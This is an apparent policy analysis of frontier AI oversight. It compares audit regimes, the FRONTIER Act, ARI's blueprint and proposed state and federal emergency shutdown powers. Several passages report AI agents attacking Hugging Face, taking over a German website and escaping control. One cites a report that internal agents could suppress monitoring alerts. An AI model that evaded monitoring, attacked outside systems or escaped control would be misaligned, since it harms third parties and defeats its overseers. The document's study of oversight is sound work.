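The disclosure was not entirely voluntary either. Hugging Face had already found the attack, told the FBI and announced it publicly, so OpenAI could have concealed only its own part in it. The public waited longer to learn that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website in May. Nobody outside the company had raised the alarm, and the takeover became public only when Reuters reported it months later.

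OpenAI also restricted the outside investigators' review to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that the investigators agreed not to judge how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how serious its security failures were or how effectively it had responded. They could explain what the agents did, but not whether managers had ignored warnings, a question on which Bonta's lawsuit partly depends.

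Senator Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. His view is hard to test because Newsom vetoed the bill. The bill would have required yearly outside audits, which might have exposed weak controls before July, but only if the auditors had examined the test environment.

Companies may also disclose less in future. In its complaint, California cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, as well as a later paper on how hard capable models are to supervise. The state has good reason to use this evidence, but a rival that published nothing would have given prosecutors less to work with. Arnold and Llerena warn that voluntary reporting exposes the most open companies to the most scrutiny. A reporting duty that applied equally to every developer would reduce this disadvantage, because failing to report would also be a violation.

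## Outside checks, and the power to act on what an assessment finds

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company limited the period that outside investigators could examine, and the investigators agreed not to judge its safeguards. A law could give reviewers a right of access and let them judge a developer's safeguards. It could also say what must happen if they find that a model is dangerous. California's SB 53 has none of these provisions. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, and several federal and state proposals would go much further.

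### Checking compliance and judging adequacy

An outside reviewer can check whether a developer followed its framework, or judge whether the framework is good enough. Suppose a framework promises 50 hours of expert attempts to defeat a model's safeguards before each release. A compliance auditor can confirm the hours and dates from staff records, but a developer that promised only five hours and spent five would also pass. Judging adequacy means deciding whether 50 hours is enough, which depends on how skilled real attackers are and how much risk is acceptable.

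Illinois has chosen compliance audits, which could catch a skipped test or an ignored threshold but not a weak framework. New York does not require audits, so its new office will depend heavily on what developers choose to tell it.

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a U.S. House bill introduced by Representative Jay Obernolte, would require both kinds of review. A frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an auditor every year to check compliance. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge, at least every six months, whether its framework and safeguards are adequate. The Commerce Department would license these organisations and set minimum requirements for frameworks.

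The bill defines adequate protection as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a lenient test for a popular product. In the earlier hypothetical case, an unprotected model added 0.02 mass-casualty attacks a year. If each attack killed 1,000 people and the reviewer valued a life at $10 million, the expected harm would be:

0.02 × 1,000 × $10 million = $200 million a year

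Under the definition alone, a model with benefits worth $1 billion a year would pass without any safeguards. The department could prevent this through its minimum requirements.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would let private firms check compliance but never adequacy. Government examiners would do all the work at first, because ARI sees no healthy market in verification yet. Private firms could later take over some compliance checks, but the government would keep doing some of them so that its staff stayed competent.

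ARI has a good reason for this division. Calling a framework adequate means deciding how much risk the public should bear, and a private firm has no obvious authority to do that. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this objection by requiring the department to approve each organisation's methods before licensing it. But two licensed organisations could still use different benchmarks, and a developer could hire whichever organisation was more lenient.

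### What an auditor can establish

The value of either kind of review depends on what the auditor can see. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is Miles Brundage of the research institute AVERI, proposes four levels of assurance. At level 1, which matches the best current practice in AI, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, they see more confidential material, take less on trust and examine the company as a whole. The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

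Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Only at level 4 could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company, so no law can currently provide that certainty. If an audit report omits its level, readers could easily assume that the auditor verified facts that the company merely supplied.

For deeper audits, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving auditors access to staff, the inner workings of models, training processes, and records of how the company allocates computing power. Because companies have legitimate reasons to worry about leaks, an auditor could read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises, or see only an AI-prepared summary. The FRONTIER Act would let developers impose such security rules, but a verification organisation would have to describe any important limit on its access in its report, so readers would at least know what it had not seen.

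Audits also go out of date. If a developer gives its model a powerful new tool two weeks after a yearly audit, users could rely on the old result for another 50 weeks. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and automatically withdraw the finding when an assumption no longer holds. The FRONTIER Act contains a version of this for the largest developers. If a verification organisation concludes that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid, it would have seven days to tell the developer and the government.

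### Building a supply of auditors

California has started to create a profession of AI auditors but does not yet require anyone to use them. Governor Newsom signed two laws in September 2026 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). SB 813 sets up a system for recognising independent verification organisations that can assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state register of auditors who check compliance with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

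Neither state's system is ready. An order from Governor Newsom gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organisations and until 1 December 2027 to complete key work on the register, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. Illinois developers must comply with the audit rules a month after the second deadline. Both states may use the same few firms.

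### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor whose income depends on the company it examines has a reason to be lenient. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

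The FRONTIER Act would let developers choose and pay their compliance auditors. It would ban developers and auditors from having a financial interest in each other, and ban developers from making payment depend on the audit's result. These rules would prevent the crudest abuses, but a developer unhappy with an audit could still hire a different auditor the following year. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

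ARI would have developers pay into a fund that the regulator runs. It would also rotate auditors and cap the share of an auditor's revenue that can come from one developer. The cap would be difficult to set in such a small industry. If an auditor earned all its income from five developers, at least one would supply 20% or more. A cap below 20% would therefore exclude every firm that specialised in those five, although such firms may have the most expertise. For this reason, ARI would adjust the cap to the size of the market.

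A state could also assign auditors itself, as Newsom's advisers recommended in November. This would remove the auditor's need to please the developer, but an official could then favour lenient or politically convenient firms. The advisers also recommended that the state license auditors and revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or expertise.

Legal liability gives auditors another reason to be careful. The FRONTIER Act would make the department revoke a verification organisation's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the organisation had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give the organisation a strong incentive to report problems. But the bill would protect licensed organisations from lawsuits over catastrophic losses, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. ARI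 accepts limited protection while government examiners duplicate the work, but opposes immunity once the public depends on private firms, because victims could not then hold a negligent auditor responsible.

### Whether a developer must reduce a risk it finds

Even an excellent audit changes little if the developer can ignore its findings. ARI objects that when a developer finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a model people already use, SB 53 contains "no requirement to mitigate that risk in any way."

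The act leaves the response to the developer's own framework, but the framework may contain a duty to act. Suppose a company learns two months after a release that its model gives dangerous help with nerve agents. If its framework commits the company to suspending a model within 48 hours of such a finding, it must do so or risk a penalty. If the framework covers nothing after release, the company can keep offering the model as before.

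ARI is therefore right about the statute, but its claim is too strong when applied to a company that has made a firm commitment. Few companies had made one when Stelling and colleagues graded their frameworks, and any company can rewrite its framework.

SB 53 may not even require developers to disclose such a finding. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially changed model, and the regular summaries they send to the state cover only internal use. A developer that later discovers a danger in an unchanged public model therefore appears to have no duty to report it unless it leads to a reportable incident.

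Other laws fill some of the gap. People who are harmed may be able to sue a company for negligence if it knew about a danger and did nothing, and California is suing OpenAI under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. But a negligence suit usually comes after somebody is hurt, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe. Companies that sign the EU's code commit to more in advance, because they agree to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable.

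### New York's ban on unreasonable risk

New York's legislature tried to close this gap with the RAISE Act, which it passed in 2025. The act required reasonable safety protocols and, as ARI describes it, barred developers from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. California's vetoed SB 1047 contained a similar ban.

American judges decide whether a risk was unreasonable in negligence cases, often by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent. In the hypothetical case, safeguards that stop 90% of misuse would prevent 0.018 attacks a year, which is worth $180 million a year at $10 billion an attack. A developer that refused to spend $5 million on the safeguards would very likely be taking an unreasonable risk. Under the FRONTIER Act's definition, the same developer could argue that it needed no safeguards because the model's total benefits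 exceeded its total risk.

The weakness of the test is that a developer has to apply it before a release, using very uncertain figures. If the true number of attacks were 100 times smaller, the safeguards would be worth $1.8 million a year and the developer could reasonably decline to pay for them. Courts usually judge negligence after an accident, when they know at least that the harm was possible.

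The amendment of March 2026 removed the ban, and the final act does not define when a risk is too great for a model to be released. No court in New York or California had the chance to decide what counts as an unreasonable risk from an AI model.

### Proposals for a power to stop a model

The federal government has already stopped a release without a law written for the purpose. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review of new models. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), a monthly legal briefing. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, and the company had to withdraw public access to both. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis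 for the controls. The department lifted them on 30 June but reserved the right to reconsider.

The FRONTIER Act would replace such improvised action with a set procedure. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verification organisation that found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order, normally after giving the company a chance to fix the problem, but immediately if there was no time for that.

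A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The company could request a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary or an official the Secretary chose would run the hearing, where the government would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. The Secretary could follow the provisional order with a 90-day final order, renewable each time the Secretary made a new finding. Apart from constitutional claims, a company could go to court only after a final order, so it might lose the use of its model for more than six weeks before a judge considered the evidence. A company that disobeyed would face a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

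ARI would involve a court much sooner. Senior officials named in the statute could halt a model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If it did, the order would stay in force while the court considered the request, up to a fixed limit. Anthropic's draft bill would leave the decision to a judge from the start. The judge could halt a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of certain listed harms. This would give developers the most protection against a rash or political decision. It could also take longer, although American judges can issue temporary orders within hours in urgent cases.

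California's proposals began with an order that Newsom signed on 18 September 2026, after the attacks by escaped AI agents. It asked state agencies whether the law should require an emergency "kill switch", outside verification of safety documents, and wider reporting of incidents in which developers lose control of a model. Some of these measures were in the bill he vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order also raised the possibility of placing verifiers permanently inside AI companies, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. These verifiers could see models that only staff use, but they might grow too close to the staff to stay independent.

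The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends state safety standards, mandatory testing by licensed organisations throughout a model's development, and incident reports within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Officials could order a model shut down if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger passed.

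| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | "Present or impending" catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce, with court review of final orders | Adequate evidence at a hearing, with the burden on the Secretary |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Foreseeable, imminent risk of listed harms | A judge | Enough to persuade the judge before a halt |
| ARI's blueprint | Present or imminent severe harm | Named officials for 72 hours, then a court | Substantial evidence, which the government must provide |
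| California's recommendations | Imminent catastrophic threat or serious risk of losing human control | State officials, with court review | Compelling evidence |

"Substantial evidence" is an established legal standard and fairly easy to meet. It generally means enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, even if another reasonable person might not. California's term, "compelling", sounds stricter, but legislators would have to define it. ARI also has a rule for disputes outside emergencies. If a developer and the regulator disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, development or release should stop until they resolve the disagreement.

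None of these proposals is law. In California, Newsom said on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, and that he would issue another order to prepare agencies to carry them out. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with the legislature on standards, verification and "real shutdown authority", according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). A special session before Becerra takes office on 4 January looks unlikely, a legislative expert told KALW in *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026).

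The federal bill would bar states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk, which would threaten the existing state acts and California's plans. The bill does not list a state shutdown power among the barred measures, so a court might have to decide whether one could survive. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin argues that Congress is increasingly unlikely to override California with weaker rules because voters have turned so strongly against AI.

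### A limit stated as risk

These emergency powers would restore a limit on results without setting a capability threshold. A very capable model with good safeguards could stay on the market, while a less capable one could be halted if it were stolen or its developer lost control of it. The proposals still leave officials or judges to decide how much risk is too much, because none of the triggers includes a probability.

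When a regulator could use emergency powers depends on whether "imminent" describes the risk or the harm. The unprotected model in the hypothetical case adds one attack every 50 years on average. Severe harm is not imminent in the ordinary sense, so ARI's emergency power would probably not apply. But the FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material. Under a literal reading, the Secretary could halt this model today because the risk is already present, even though nobody expects an attack soon. A company's lawyers would reply that this reading makes "imminent" meaningless.

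If courts accepted the narrower reading, the emergency power would not cover most of the danger from a model like this, because the risk of an attack would continue for years without ever becoming an emergency. Ordinary safety standards would have to address that risk, and they could bring back capability thresholds. ARI would require every framework to state the test results or model behaviour at which the developer must respond, and the regulator would set minimum standards for those frameworks. The regulator could therefore specify a capability at which stronger safeguards become compulsory, and revise it as the evidence changed.

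California's advisers propose a different kind of limit for AI systems that develop their successors. The state could cap the computing power a company devotes to automated AI research once that research creates a material risk of catastrophe. The report does not recommend an immediate cap. The campaign group behind AI Special Session's *Newsom* opposes that decision because the danger may become clear only when it is too late. Officials can measure computing power more easily than risk, but it is no better a guide to danger here than in the coverage thresholds.

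### Expertise and independence

An official who can halt a model needs to understand it. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The Commerce centre has no permanent head, and its staff have informally begun reporting to a White House office. The White House told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

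Congress could give the centre more money and let it pay competitive salaries, which ARI recommends for government examiners. Political independence may be harder to secure. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that one court permanently blocked a key measure against the company on constitutional and procedural grounds, while another upheld a separate measure. A government in such a dispute could misuse a power to halt models, which is a good argument for early court review.

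### Mistaken limits

Officials will also make honest mistakes, and false alarms could outnumber real dangers. Suppose they examine 50 models a year, one of which is dangerous, with a test that detects 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. On average, they would flag 0.9 dangerous models and 4.9 safe ones, so about 84% of the flagged models would be safe. White House adviser David Sacks has warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of models and hinder innovation. This example supports his concern, but it is also a reason to keep orders short and let companies correct problems quickly, since a missed danger could do far more harm than a few weeks of lost sales.

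Long-term rules are harder to correct. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise its coverage thresholds but not lower them. If more efficient training produced dangerous models below the thresholds, only Congress could extend the law to cover them. ARI's blueprint has the opposite problem. The regulator could relax a technical rule if better methods kept people equally safe, but it could never accept a lower margin of safety than it had required before, so an excessive margin would be hard to correct. The blueprint would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which would at least force legislators to look at such mistakes.

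### Penalties and candour

The most difficult objection is that a power to halt models would strengthen the incentive not to investigate that Coglianese and Lazer describe. Suppose another month of testing has a 10% chance of revealing a danger that would lead to a 45-day halt, and that the halt would cost the company $20 million a day. The expected cost of looking is:

0.1 × 45 × $20 million = $90 million

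If the company violated its framework for 30 days by skipping the tests, the FRONTIER Act's ordinary penalty of $1 million a day would total at most $30 million, and the company would still save money. Its employees might also write less in emails and reports if verifiers could read them and had to pass on signs of serious danger.

ARI proposes that no developer should face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone, and that companies should be able to correct mistakes in their filings in good faith. This would make it safer to admit an error, but the larger incentive in the example would remain, because the company loses money from the halt rather than from a fine for disclosure. Legislators could not promise to leave a model on the market just because its developer was honest about the danger.

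They could instead make ignorance less useful to the developer. If outside testers will examine the model anyway, a company gains by finding and fixing problems before they do. The FRONTIER Act would support this by having each verification report go to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not have it softened beforehand. But the testers would need enough access and skill to find what the company preferred not to look for, and according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, no one can yet carry out the audits most resistant to deception.
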